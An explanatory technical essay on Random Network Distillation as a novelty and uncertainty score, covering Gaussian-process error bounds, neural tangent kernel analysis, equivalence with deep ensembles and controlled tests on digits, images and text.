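*Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound on the average error of any predictor, however it was found, provided it depends on the target only through the target's outputs on the training data. The strongest form of the result also assumes that the target is a random draw from a Gaussian process, a kind of probability distribution over functions that wide random networks approximately follow. The bound is the uncertainty about the target's output that remains after seeing the training data.

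### Priors, posteriors and Gaussian processes

A prior is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity before any data arrive, and a posterior is the distribution over the same quantity given the data. In RND the unknown quantity is a function, the target network. The prior follows from how the network's random weights are drawn. Each output computed from the target network rules out the functions that disagree with it, and the posterior covers the functions that remain.

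A Gaussian process is a prior over functions that makes the posterior easy to calculate. Under this prior, the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. A mean and a kernel define the process. The mean is taken here to be zero everywhere, and the kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. The larger this covariance, the more we can learn about the value at one input from the value at the other.

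Suppose the prior variance is 1 at every input, and the data consist of the value y at a single input. If ρ is the correlation between that value and the value at a new input, the posterior at the new input has mean ρy and variance 1 − ρ². A common kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the inputs. It gives these results:

| Distance from the training input | Correlation ρ | Posterior variance |
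|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

With many training inputs X, matrices take the place of these numbers. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, give the standard formula for the posterior variance at a new input x:

k(x, x) − k(x, X) k(X, X)⁻¹ k(X, x).

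The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the part the data explain. The observed values don't appear in the formula, so the posterior variance depends only on where the data lie. It would make a good novelty score, since it is zero at visited inputs and close to the prior variance far from them. But computing it requires inverting a matrix with one row for every observation, which is impractical for the 120 million observations of a standard RND run.

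A wide random network is close to a Gaussian process because its output is the sum of contributions from many neurons with independent random weights, and such sums tend toward a normal distribution. The match is exact in the limit of infinite width. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) explains that, for networks with one hidden layer, the activation function and the variances of the initial weights determine the kernel. Ross (2025), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, proves bounds on the gap between deep networks of finite width and their Gaussian limit, at any finite set of inputs.

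### A floor under the average error

Let f(x) be the target's output at a new input, and let h(x) be the predictor's output there. Let μ(x) and σ²(x) be the posterior mean and variance of f(x) given the data. For a network with one output, Ciosek and colleagues prove that

E[(f(x) − h(x))²] = σ²(x) + E[(μ(x) − h(x))²].

The left side is the expected RND error. The last term is an average of squares and cannot be negative, so the expected error is at least the posterior variance. With k outputs, the same equation holds for each one.

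The proof takes a few lines. Write f − h as (f − μ) + (μ − h) and square it, which gives

(f − μ)² + 2(f − μ)(μ − h) + (μ − h)².

With the data fixed, we average over all the targets that agree with them. The first term averages to σ², by definition. In the second term, μ − h is constant because μ and h depend only on the data, and f − μ averages to zero, so the term disappears. Only σ² and (μ − h)² are left.

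For example, suppose the target's value at the training input is 0.5, and the new input is at distance 1. The posterior mean is then 0.30 and the posterior variance 0.63. A predictor that outputs 0.30 has an expected squared error of 0.63, which is the lowest possible. Repeating the training value, 0.5, gives an expected error of 0.67, outputting 0 gives 0.72, and outputting −1 gives 2.33.

The predictor's random starting weights don't affect the argument, provided that the program draws them independently of the target. The argument also holds when an RND agent chooses which screens to visit. Its choices depend on the bonuses it has received, which the program computed from target outputs that already count as part of the data.

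A better optimiser can therefore reduce only the second term of the equation. Even the best possible predictor, which outputs the posterior mean everywhere, has an expected error of σ². The theorem does not imply that gradient descent reaches the posterior mean, and Zanger and colleagues show that in very wide networks ordinary RND training generally reaches a different function.

Copying the target's weights avoids the bound because a copy depends on more than the target's outputs on the data. If h = f, then μ − h is no longer constant once the data are fixed. The middle term of the square becomes −2(f − μ)², which averages to −2σ², and the last term averages to σ². The total is σ² − 2σ² + σ² = 0. Burda and colleagues describe this case when they give the target network itself as an example of a perfect predictor. Initialising the predictor with a blend of the target's weights and random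 weights also breaks the assumption, since the predictor then contains information about the target that did not come from the data.

The bound is an average over random targets, and RND draws only one. With a single output, a predictor can be right by luck. If it outputs the posterior mean, its squared error at a given unseen input has about an 8% chance of being below 1% of σ². More outputs make such luck rare. Zanger and colleagues show that the outputs of an infinitely wide network are independent, even though they share hidden layers. With 128 independent outputs, the squared error averaged over the outputs has a standard deviation of only 12.5% of σ².

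### Other random targets, and growing data

A real target network has finite width, so it is not exactly a Gaussian process. Ciosek and colleagues also prove a weaker result, Lemma 1, for any random process whose outputs have finite variance and are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Randomly initialised networks normally meet both conditions.

The result is weaker because the posterior variance of a non-Gaussian process can depend on the values the target takes on the data, while that of a Gaussian process does not. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the target is zero everywhere or a draw from a Gaussian process with variance 1. If the target is zero on all the data, it is almost certainly the zero function, and the posterior variance is zero everywhere. Otherwise, the variance is close to 1 far from the data. By Lemma 1, the error there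 is at least the average of the two cases, about 0.5, but a predictor can match the target perfectly in the first case.

Lemma 1 therefore applies to a finite network without approximation, but the floor is now the network's own posterior variance. This can be much lower than the posterior variance of the Gaussian process the network resembles. Even if the network's outputs at a few inputs are close to normally distributed, that is weak evidence of how much uncertainty remains after millions of outputs have been observed.

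In the paper's companion result, the error shrinks to zero as the data grow, provided that training keeps fitting the target on ever larger datasets and that the predictor is bounded and does not change too fast between nearby inputs. When the target also changes slowly, the error shrinks because a new input from the same source usually has a training input close by, where predictor and target agree. If each function changes by at most 3 per unit of distance and the nearest training input is 0.01 away, their outputs on the new input can differ by at most 0.06.

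The lower bound alone does not make a target useful, because the kernel also has to relate nearby screens to each other. Otherwise the bonus would never fade in familiar rooms, which is the same problem a very deep target would have.

### When the data determine the target

The lower bound does not guarantee any error where the posterior variance is zero. Ciosek and colleagues illustrate this with linear functions, since two points fix a line. Let the target be f(x) = ax + b, where a and b are independent normal variables with variance 1. This is a Gaussian process with kernel 1 + xx′. At x = 3 the prior variance is 1 + 9 = 10. An exact output at x = 1 reduces the variance at x = 3 to 2, and another at x = 0 reduces it to zero at every x. A predictor that fits a straight line through the two points therefore matches the target everywhere. One that fits a curve through them still has errors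 at other inputs, but the theorem does not guarantee those errors.

The floor can also be low but not zero. Stretching the earlier kernel by a factor of 10, to exp(−d²/200), makes the target vary more slowly. At a distance of 3 from a single training input, the posterior variance is 0.09, compared with almost 1 for the original kernel. A predictor that generalises well could have a low error on such an input even though the agent has never been near it.

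A more extreme case arises because programs usually generate "random" weights from a number called the seed. If someone knows the code and that the seed has 32 bits, only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, targets are possible. Suppose that each output contains about 20 bits that vary unpredictably from one seed to the next. About 4,096 wrong seeds would match the first output exactly, and the expected number that also match the second is 0.004. Three or four outputs therefore almost always leave only the true seed, and a target with several outputs can provide them all on one screen. Once only the true seed remains, the posterior variance is zero for every input.

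The search is feasible. If testing a seed takes a millisecond, testing all of them takes about 50 days on one processor, or 72 minutes on a thousand. The search is a "sufficiently powerful optimisation algorithm" in the objection's sense, and it never reads the target's weights. But it uses information that the Gaussian process leaves out, which is why the process still assigns positive variance to the same target.

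Gradient descent does not search this way, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated weights and so give it no slope to follow. Searching for a 128-bit seed would be infeasible by any method, even though a handful of outputs would be enough to identify it. The posterior variance measures the uncertainty that remains once everything the data imply has been worked out, which can take far more computation than any real optimiser can do. The theorem gives a lower bound on the error, and in cases like this one the actual error can stay well above it.

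Even without a seed, finitely many outputs can be enough to identify the function a finite network computes. Sontag's *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification* proves this for functions that depend analytically on their input and on r parameters. Analytic means that a convergent power series describes the function around every point. For such functions, exact outputs at 2r + 1 random inputs are enough to distinguish any two parameter settings that give different functions. Two settings together have 2r free numbers, and requiring them to agree on an output typically removes one degree of freedom, so no two settings that give different functions agree on all 2r + 1 outputs. For a network with 100,000 weights and an analytic activation function such as tanh, 200,001 outputs would be enough. By contrast, a Gaussian process with the exponential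 kernel above has positive posterior variance at every new input, however many exact outputs are known.

Sontag's theorem has conditions that matter for RND. It assumes exact measurements, but on a computer two parameter settings can agree on all the data to within rounding error and still differ a lot elsewhere. It also assumes random inputs, whereas many pixels on a game's screens never change or always change together. The theorem fails for functions that are smooth but not analytic. Sontag's counterexample is a function that is zero until the input passes a threshold. If all the data lie below two possible thresholds, the function is zero on the data either way, so the data can't determine which threshold is correct. ReLU neurons whose kinks lie outside the data pose the same problem, although according to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), someone who can choose the inputs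 can often overcome it.

*Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student network can imitate a teacher closely on its training inputs and still have a large error on other inputs. The largest teacher had 512 hidden neurons and 407,000 parameters, and its students had four times as many hidden neurons. After training on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the students had a mean squared error of about 0.0001 on those images and about 5 on pictures of clothing. RND needs this difference in error between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

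Beiser and colleagues then enlarged the training set to 180,000 images. They still could not recover all of the teacher's neurons using rotated digits, but they recovered the weights almost exactly, with an average cosine distance of 0.00000003, using copies in which each pixel had been brightened or darkened by a random amount. The two sets were the same size, so the number of images can't explain the difference. They attribute it to how strongly the images vary the inputs to the teacher's hidden neurons. Their teachers were trained networks, so the figures may not carry over to random targets, but an RND predictor has no comparable supply of artificial images.

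In *Sequencing the Neurome*, Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024) went further by choosing each batch of inputs based on what the students had learned so far. They trained a population of students with the same architecture as the target, used gradients to construct the inputs on which the students disagreed most, and then trained the students on the target's outputs for those inputs. With 5.5 million queries, they recovered all 1.6 million parameters of a network, each to within 0.0001. They assumed a known architecture and known statistics for the initial weights, and the method often failed on networks that narrow and then widen again.

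Gradient training can therefore produce an essentially perfect copy of a fairly large network. An RND agent searches in a similar way to Goldfeder and colleagues, because the bonus leads it to inputs on which its predictor is wrong, but the agent is limited to screens that the game can show.

### Uncertainty about the zero function

The link between RND and posterior uncertainty is older than the theorem. Burda and colleagues point to a method from *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018), which trains an ensemble of networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random network, called its prior function. Training adjusts the trainable network so that the sum fits the data. The members therefore agree where there are data, but elsewhere the random networks make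 them disagree unless the trainable networks happen to cancel the random ones.

For linear functions with normally distributed weights and noise, this procedure is exact. Osband and colleagues prove that each member is a sample from the posterior if the program does three things:

1. It draws the weights of the prior function from the prior.
2. It adds fresh random noise to every label in the data.
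3. It fits the trainable part with a penalty on the size of its weights.

If every label is zero, the trainable network must learn to output the negative of the prior function on the data. Apart from the sign, this is the same task as RND's, and the sum of the two networks is the difference between predictor and target. Burda and colleagues therefore describe the RND error as a measure of uncertainty in predicting the constant zero function. Each output dimension of the two networks corresponds to one ensemble member, and the mean squared error estimates the ensemble's variance.

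In the linear case, as in a Gaussian process, the posterior variance does not depend on the labels. A function that is always zero therefore gives the same variance as real labels with the same noise would, so the program can measure the uncertainty relevant to the game without any real labels.

RND, however, leaves out the noise, which changes the result. Let f(x) = θx, where θ has prior variance 1, and suppose we have three observations at x = 1 with noise variance 1. The posterior variance of θ is 1/4, and the procedure of Osband and colleagues gives the same value. Removing the added noise but keeping the penalty lowers the expected squared error to 1/16, and removing both lowers it to zero. Since RND's target has no noise, one exact output at a screen removes all uncertainty about the target there. The bonus lasts for more than one visit only because gradient descent needs many updates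 to fit that output. How quickly the bonus fades is therefore a poor guide to how many visits an agent needs when the rewards themselves are noisy.

Osband and colleagues addressed a failure similar to the one in the objection to RND. If an agent has never received a reward, an ensemble without prior functions may learn to predict zero reward even for states the agent has never visited. The members then agree everywhere, and the agent has no reason to explore. Adding a fixed random network to each member as a prior function makes this less likely, because the trainable part would have to cancel the fixed network's output on unseen states too.

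They tested this on a grid with N rows, up to 60. The agent drops one row per step and moves left or right. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and only an agent that moves right every time collects a reward of 1 at the end. Random exploration needs on the order of 2ᴺ attempts to find that reward. Of three types of 20-member ensemble, only the one with prior functions scaled to large grids, and its learning time grew roughly as N³.

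Another of the three replaced the prior functions with a penalty that pulled each member's weights toward their random starting values. Osband and colleagues prove that this also produces exact posterior samples for linear functions, but with neural networks it performed far worse than prior functions. They suggest that a penalty on the weights may do little to control a large network's outputs, and that training the network alongside a fixed random one may control them more effectively.

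## What error is left when gradient descent runs to the end?

The lower bound applies to the best possible predictor, but RND uses the predictor that gradient descent finds. For very wide networks, an exact formula gives that predictor's error at every input and every moment of training. The formula depends on two kernels, one describing how the networks' outputs vary before training and the other describing how training changes them.

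### How training on one input changes the others

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a gradient step on one input changes a network's output on another. For a predictor f̂ with one output, it is

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f̂(x) · ∇f̂(x′),

where ∇f̂(x) lists how fast the output at x changes with each weight, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If the output at x′ is too high by 1, a small gradient step on x′ with learning rate η lowers the output at x by ηΘ(x, x′).

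For example, the output of f̂(x) = ax + b changes at rate x with a and at rate 1 with b, so Θ(x, x′) = xx′ + 1. Suppose the output at x′ = 2 is too high by 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. One step of training on this input alone lowers the output there by 0.5. It also lowers the output at 3 by 0.7, a larger change, and leaves the output at −0.5 unchanged.

The kernel of this straight-line model never changes, because the two rates don't depend on a and b. In a neural network, the rates do depend on the weights, so the kernel varies with the random start and changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel becomes the same for every random start and stays fixed throughout training. A wide network has so many weights that each needs to move only slightly for the output to change a lot. Lee,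 Xiao and colleagues proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) that with a small enough learning rate, a wide network stays close throughout training to a model that is linear in its weights, though still nonlinear in its input.

The NTK Θ differs from the covariance kernel k, which describes how the outputs of a randomly initialised network vary together. Θ is a sum of contributions from each layer's weights, and the last layer's contribution equals k.

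### The error that remains

Let ε(x) = f̂(x) − f(x) be the difference between predictor and target at x, so that the RND error is its square. The target never changes, so ε changes only when the predictor does. Zanger and colleagues derive the equation

dε(x)/dt = −Θ(x, X) ε(X),

where X is the set of training inputs, ε(X) is the list of errors on them, and t is training time. The right side contains only errors on training inputs. Gradient descent therefore never works directly on the error at an unseen input, which changes only as a side effect of corrections elsewhere.

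On the training inputs, the errors decay exponentially to zero. At any other input, the error approaches

ε∞(x) = ε₀(x) − A ε₀(X), with A = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹.

Here ε₀ is the error before training, and A is a row of coefficients, one for each training input. When x is itself a training input, the coefficient is 1 for that input and 0 for the others, so the remaining error is zero. For any other x, A ε₀(X) estimates the initial error at x by interpolating from the initial errors on the data, and the remaining error is the difference between the actual initial error and that estimate. The formula requires the matrix Θ(X, X) to have an inverse. Jacot and colleagues proved that it does for distinct inputs of equal length, if the network has at least one hidden layer and its activation function is not a polynomial.

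By this point the training loss is zero. Running gradient descent for longer, or computing its limit directly, gives the same function, so in this setting the error on unseen inputs does not come from unfinished optimisation. Another method could fit the data equally well and reach a different function, but the lower bound would still apply to that function.

The expected size of the remaining error follows from how the two networks start. If they have the same architecture and the program draws their weights independently from the same distribution, the initial error has variance 2k(x, x). Zanger and colleagues prove that the final error is normally distributed with mean zero and variance 2v(x), where

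v(x) = k(x, x) − 2A k(X, x) + A k(X, X) Aᵀ.

The posterior variance σ²(x) is the minimum of this expression over all coefficients A, so the expected RND error is at least twice the lower bound. Half of this error comes from the target and half from the predictor's random starting function, which training cancels on the data but not everywhere else.

### The gap between two ensemble members

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starts. In the limit of infinite width, a member that starts as the function f₀ and trains on labels Y ends with the output AY + f₀(x) − A f₀(X). Subtracting one member's output from another's cancels the labels and leaves the formula for ε∞(x), with one member's starting function in place of the predictor's and the other's in place of the target. A trained predictor therefore differs from its untrained target by exactly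 as much as two trained ensemble members would differ if one started from the predictor's initial weights and the other from the target's weights.

The factor of two arises because each member has variance v(x), so the difference between two independent members has variance 2v(x). Half the expected RND error therefore equals the ensemble variance. One corollary in Zanger and colleagues' paper omits the factor of one half, although its proof sketch divides by two and their later theorem for networks with several outputs includes it. The factor doesn't affect an exploration bonus, which the program rescales anyway, but it would matter to anyone who used the raw RND error as an estimate of ensemble variance.

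According to the later theorem, half the mean squared error over K outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of K + 1 ensemble members. The ensemble needs the extra member because a sample variance uses deviations from the members' own average. These always add up to zero, so K + 1 members provide only K independent pieces of information. RND's errors have an expected value of zero, so no average has to be estimated. With four outputs, RND is as precise as an ensemble of five networks, and both estimates have a standard deviation of 71% of their mean. With 128 outputs, it is as precise as an ensemble of 129 networks, but only one network has to be trained. This equivalence requires the outputs to be independent, which is guaranteed only at infinite width.

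The equivalence gives RND a justification it had lacked, but it does not show that the error is high on unfamiliar inputs. The error is high where the members of an ensemble would disagree, and they can agree on inputs that none of them was trained on.

### A target that gives a Bayesian posterior

Lee and colleagues point out that the variance v(x) is generally not the posterior variance of any probabilistic model, because it mixes two kernels, Θ and k. If only the last layer trains, Θ equals k and v(x) is a posterior variance.

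Zanger and colleagues get the same kind of result with all layers training by changing the target. The remaining error would have the variance of a posterior if the initial error had covariance Θ. The predictor's random start already supplies k, the last layer's share of Θ, so the target has to supply the share of the earlier layers. To build such a target, they take the gradient of the predictor's output at its starting weights, multiply each entry for the earlier layers by an independent random number, ignore the last layer, and add up the results. After training, the error at x has variance

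Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x),

which is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ. There is no factor of two, because the two shares add up to Θ once. Adding the error of one output to a separate estimate of the posterior mean gives a random sample from the posterior.

This makes the score easier to interpret, but it doesn't prevent overgeneralisation, since a posterior variance can itself be low on unfamiliar inputs.

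### One training input

A small example shows how much depends on the kernel's width. Suppose there is one training input, both k and Θ equal exp(−d²/2) at distance d, and the predictor starts as the zero function. By time t, gradient descent has removed a share 1 − exp(−t) of the error on the training input. At distance d, the predictor's output is exp(−d²/2) times its output on the training input. Averaging the squared error over random targets gives

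1 − exp(−d²)(1 − exp(−2t)).

| Where | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training input | 1 | 0.135 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Distance 1 | 1 | 0.682 | 0.633 | 0.632 |
| Distance 2 | 1 | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Distance 1, both kernels ten times wider | 1 | 0.144 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

At distance 1, the error stops falling at 0.632. If the predictor started as a random function with the same kernel, every error in the table would double.

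With both kernels ten times wider, the error at distance 1 falls to about 0.01. The optimiser is unchanged and fits the training input equally well, so the overgeneralisation comes entirely from the kernels and does not require a stronger optimiser.

Longer training improves the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. With the wide kernels, at t = 1 the error at distance 1 is only 1.06 times the error on the training input, but at t = 3 it is 5 times as large. The ratio keeps growing because the error on the training input goes to zero and the error at distance 1 doesn't. In this example, a weak optimiser is therefore worse for RND than a strong one. The absolute size of the error still matters, because an error of 0.01 is hard to detect if the predictor has not finished fitting other familiar inputs.

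The exploration bonus is easier to erase in gaps between training inputs than in the space beyond them, because the target's values on both sides of a gap constrain its values in between. With the original kernels and training inputs at −1 and 1, the final error is 0.35 at 0 and 0.63 at 2, although both points are at distance 1 from the nearest training input. Doubling the width of the kernels lowers these errors to 0.03 and 0.15.

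*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) reports this in finite networks. On a synthetic regression task, it compares a plain ten-member ensemble with networks that each include a fixed random part, as in the randomised prior functions of Osband and colleagues. Uncertainty collapsed between clusters of training data in the plain ensemble, and also when the fixed part was a random ReLU network. The random ReLU network was approximately linear over the whole range. The clusters on either side of a gap determine a nearly straight line within it, so the trainable part can learn to cancel the fixed part there too. Uncertainty stayed high in the gap when the fixed part was made of random cosine waves. RND also trains a network to match a fixed random one, so a nearly linear target should cause the same failure.

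### When the two kernels differ

The one-input example used the same kernel for the target and the predictor. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, give a formula in which the two can differ. Let k_t be the covariance kernel of the target, K_t the matrix of its values on the training inputs, and A the interpolation coefficients from the predictor's NTK. As the number of outputs grows, the RND error at x, averaged over the outputs, converges to

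k_t(x, x) − 2A k_t(X, x) + A K_t Aᵀ.

They call this the cross-kernel residual variance. The predictor's output at x is A f(X), a weighted combination of the target's outputs on the training data. The error is therefore f(x) − A f(X), and the formula gives its variance. The first term is the variance of the target's output at x. The second lowers the error to the extent that the predictor gives weight to training inputs whose target outputs are correlated with the target's output at x. The third is the variance of the predictor's output at x.

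The formula has the same form as v(x), but it leaves out the predictor's random initialisation. The formula therefore gives half the error that Zanger and colleagues found when the networks share an architecture and the predictor fits the data exactly. The derivation uses only the covariance of the target, so it also holds for random targets that are not Gaussian processes.

With one training input, the formula becomes 1 − 2ac + a², where a is the predictor's kernel at distance d and c is the target's. In the table, "narrow" means exp(−d²/2) and "wide" means exp(−d²/200).

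| Target kernel | Predictor kernel | Error at distance 1 | Error at distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Narrow | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Narrow | Wide | 0.78 | 1.89 |
| Wide | Narrow | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Wide | Wide | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Only the last combination gives a low error at both distances. A predictor with a wide kernel extends the value it learned on the training input far beyond that input. If the target has a narrow kernel, its value at distance 3 is almost unrelated to the learned value, and the error is larger than if the predictor had output zero. If the target's kernel is also wide, the learned value is still nearly right there and the error is low. With a wide target and a narrow predictor, the error at distance 3 is high because the predictor's output has returned to zero.

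When the two kernels are identical and the predictor starts at zero, A gives the posterior mean and the error equals the lower bound. This is the worst case for RND, because no predictor can guess the target better away from the data. Ordinary RND is fairly close to this case. Designers usually give the two networks the same architecture so that the predictor can fit the target, but this also tends to make the predictor generalise in the way the target varies. The match isn't exact, because the predictor generalises according to Θ and the target varies according to k.

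### Directions that the predictor learns slowly

With many training inputs, we can divide the initial error into patterns across the data, such as an equal error on every screen, or a positive error on one group of screens and a negative error on another. The NTK determines a set of patterns that gradient descent corrects independently. Jacot and colleagues show that the error along pattern i shrinks as exp(−λᵢt), where λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue under the NTK.

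These speeds can differ greatly. For a batch of 512 handwritten digits, they estimated the three largest eigenvalues at 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first pattern is almost constant across the digits. By the time the error along it has fallen to 1% of its initial size, the error along the second is still at 90%. For kernels of the type exp(−d²/2), the error falls slowly along patterns that vary rapidly from one input to the next.

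Jeong and colleagues combine these speeds with the variance of the target along each pattern. They add a penalty of strength δ that keeps the predictor from fitting the data exactly. Pattern i then contributes

(δ/(λᵢ + δ))² × (variance of the target along pattern i)

to the error on the training data, for each output. Suppose δ = 0.1 and there are two patterns, a fast one with λ = 10 and a slow one with λ = 0.01. The first factor is about 0.0001 for the fast pattern and 0.83 for the slow one. If the target has variance 5 along the fast pattern and 0.001 along the slow one, the total is about 0.001. Moving one unit of the target's variance from the fast pattern to the slow one raises the total to 0.83. An error therefore survives where the target varies in directions that the predictor learns slowly, and it collapses if the target hardly varies in those directions.

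Jeong and colleagues use this to explain overgeneralisation. If both networks have the same architecture, their kernels should favour similar patterns, so most of the target's variance lies in the patterns the predictor learns fastest, and little error remains.

This suggests how the error behaves on unseen inputs but doesn't fully explain it. The decomposition into patterns applies to the training error and depends on a penalty that standard RND does not use. Without the penalty, the training error in theory eventually goes to zero along every pattern, and only the cross-kernel formula describes the error at other inputs. The training error and the error at other inputs are connected because the patterns learned quickly tend to be smooth. A few observations determine a smooth function over a wide area, whereas a rapidly varying function can take almost any value between them.

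The decomposition also suggests a drawback to making the target vary more in the directions that the predictor learns slowly. The extra variation protects the novelty signal in unseen places, but it also makes familiar places look new for longer. RND has no penalty, but its training stops long before the limit, which has a similar effect, so the slowly learned patterns still leave an error on screens that the agent has already visited many times.

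### What the theory leaves out

Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training. When Jacot and colleagues trained networks for 200 steps, the kernel grew noticeably at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000. The trained functions can still be close to what the theory predicts. On a problem with four training points, their spread across random initialisations was close to the prediction even at width 50. Lee and colleagues also found good agreement for some practical architectures, including a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier.

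RND differs from these tests in the amount of data. The infinite-width limit assumes a fixed dataset and a network with far more weights than training inputs. If the inputs outnumber the weights, the matrix Θ(X, X) has no inverse, and the formula for the remaining error no longer applies as written. A standard run probably supplies many more observations than the predictor has weights. That much data could come close to determining a finite target network, so the remaining error may be smaller than the theory predicts.

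The theory also omits feature learning, in which the hidden neurons adapt to the data. In the limit, individual weights barely move, so the predictor can't approach the target's weights the way Martinelli and colleagues' student networks approached their teachers'. The theory rules out such copying by assumption, so it can't be used to argue that gradient descent would never copy a finite target. Jeong and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a random target contains no meaningful structure for the predictor to extract, but the target does have hidden neurons that a predictor could match. Zanger and colleagues leave open how far their results extend to networks that learn features.

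The theory also assumes that every update uses the whole dataset and takes an infinitesimal step. An RND predictor makes a few larger updates on each batch before moving to the next. It may never learn the patterns that are slow to learn, and it can lose accuracy on screens that have not appeared recently.

An agent's data change as it learns, and the RND error partly determines where it goes. If the two kernels match and the predictor starts at zero, adding a training input can only lower the expected error elsewhere, but if the kernels differ, it can raise that error. With the narrow target and the wide predictor, a single training input raised the expected error from 1 to 1.89 at a distance of 3, so visiting one room could increase the bonus for another.

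The agent must also be able to follow a bonus that keeps changing. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested this in a U-shaped maze without task reward. More and more neurons became inactive during training, and the agent eventually stopped reaching new areas. They prevented this by periodically moving some weights part of the way toward fresh random values in the networks that estimate future novelty and choose actions. They did not reset the network whose error measures novelty, so exploration can stall even when the novelty score still works.

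## What have controlled tests of the predictor found?

According to the formulas for very wide networks, gradient descent leaves an error on unseen inputs, but this error can be tiny in gaps between training inputs. Researchers can check this by training a predictor on a fixed dataset and measuring its error on other inputs. Because no agent is choosing the data, they know exactly which inputs the predictor has seen.

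### Handwritten digits

Burda and colleagues answered the objection with a test of this kind on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a predictor to match a random target network on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, then measured its error on unseen images of the other digit. The zeros stood for states an agent has visited often, and the other digit for states it has rarely visited. They repeated the test with different digits and proportions, and averaged the results over ten runs.

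Every predictor trained on the same total number of images. With 5,000 images, for example, one predictor might train on 4,990 zeros and 10 sevens, and another on 4,000 zeros and 1,000 sevens. The error on new images of the second digit fell as its share of the training data rose. This drop can't be due to training on more images overall.

If gradient descent had found a perfect copy of the target, the error on new sevens would have been zero whether the data contained 10 sevens or 1,000. The test therefore rules out the literal form of the objection for the setup that Burda and colleagues used. They concluded more broadly that standard gradient-based methods don't overgeneralise in this way. One setup is weak evidence for that, because they did not vary the optimiser, the size of the predictor or the length of training, and the paper does not give these settings for the digit test.

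The length of training matters because the error on rare digits could be high for two reasons. Ten images of sevens may not contain enough information to determine the target's output on other sevens, in which case further training can't remove the error. Or gradient descent may have made little progress on the sevens, since ten images among thousands hardly affect the average error it minimises. A stronger optimiser would threaten the signal only in the second case. Training the same predictor for ten times as long would help to tell the two cases apart, because the error on new sevens would level off in the first and keep falling toward zero in the second.

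The published curves also compare different predictors' errors on the rarer digit only. An agent compares the bonuses that one predictor assigns to different states, so it matters how much higher that predictor's error is on a seven than on a zero, which the curves don't show.

Using zeros as the familiar class probably made the test easier for RND. A zero has an empty middle, where most other digits have ink. Training a fully connected predictor mostly on zeros therefore barely adjusts the weights attached to those pixels, and training on a new digit then changes them.

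### Images and text from another source

Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues, who proved the lower bound on the average error, also tested the score on common image-recognition tasks in their 2020 paper. They reported that it outperformed deep ensembles at detecting images from outside the training distribution and at calibration, which is how well the stated uncertainty matches the classifier's mistakes.

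RND could have this advantage even if it measures the same thing as the disagreement within an ensemble. For infinitely wide networks, the two scores estimate the same variance, apart from a factor of two, but a small ensemble's estimate is much noisier. Suppose the true variance at one input is twice that at another, and the estimates at the two inputs are independent. An ensemble of five networks then ranks the inputs in the wrong order 26% of the time, compared with less than 0.01% for RND with 128 independent outputs. A comparison with small ensembles can therefore favour RND even if both methods fail to detect the same unfamiliar inputs.

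Results on text were weaker. *Distributionally Robust Recurrent Decoders with Random Network Distillation* (2021) adds RND detectors to a small recurrent language model, which keeps a summary of earlier text in its internal state. When the RND error on that state is high, the model scales the state down, so it relies less on the earlier text. In a version that splits words into common fragments, the average RND error was generally higher on text from other domains than on text like the training data, but only slightly, and this measure failed on Wikitext-2, a test set of Wikipedia articles.

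The detectors were still useful for prediction. After training on Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly newspaper text, the model predicted text from all the other domains substantially better than the baselines did, and familiar text almost as well. Results were mixed after training on Wikitext-2. So a score that only slightly separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs can still help a program make gradual adjustments. It would be much less reliable as an alarm, which needs a threshold that most familiar inputs stay below and most unfamiliar ones exceed.

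The experiments also had a problem with the input, because the version that used whole words replaced every word outside its vocabulary with the same marker. Passages full of unknown words became full of identical markers, and no novelty score could recover the differences between those words. Some unfamiliar test sets were easier for the model to predict than familiar ones.

### Does the match with ensembles hold at finite width?

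Zanger and colleagues checked whether their equivalence between RND and deep ensembles, which they proved for infinitely wide networks, holds approximately for finite ones. They drew 10 training points and 5,000 test points from the same normal distribution in three dimensions. On the training points, they trained 512 separate networks to fit the function

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃,

and a single RND predictor with 512 outputs to match its random target. All the networks had two layers, and full-batch gradient descent trained them with a learning rate of 0.1. At each test point, Zanger and colleagues compared the variance across the 512 networks with the RND error.

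As the networks became wider, the average squared difference between the two scores fell sharply, and the scores became more strongly correlated across test points and closer in scale. Zanger and colleagues report that this trend is already present at practical widths. They found the same trend for the modified target that makes the RND error match a Bayesian posterior.

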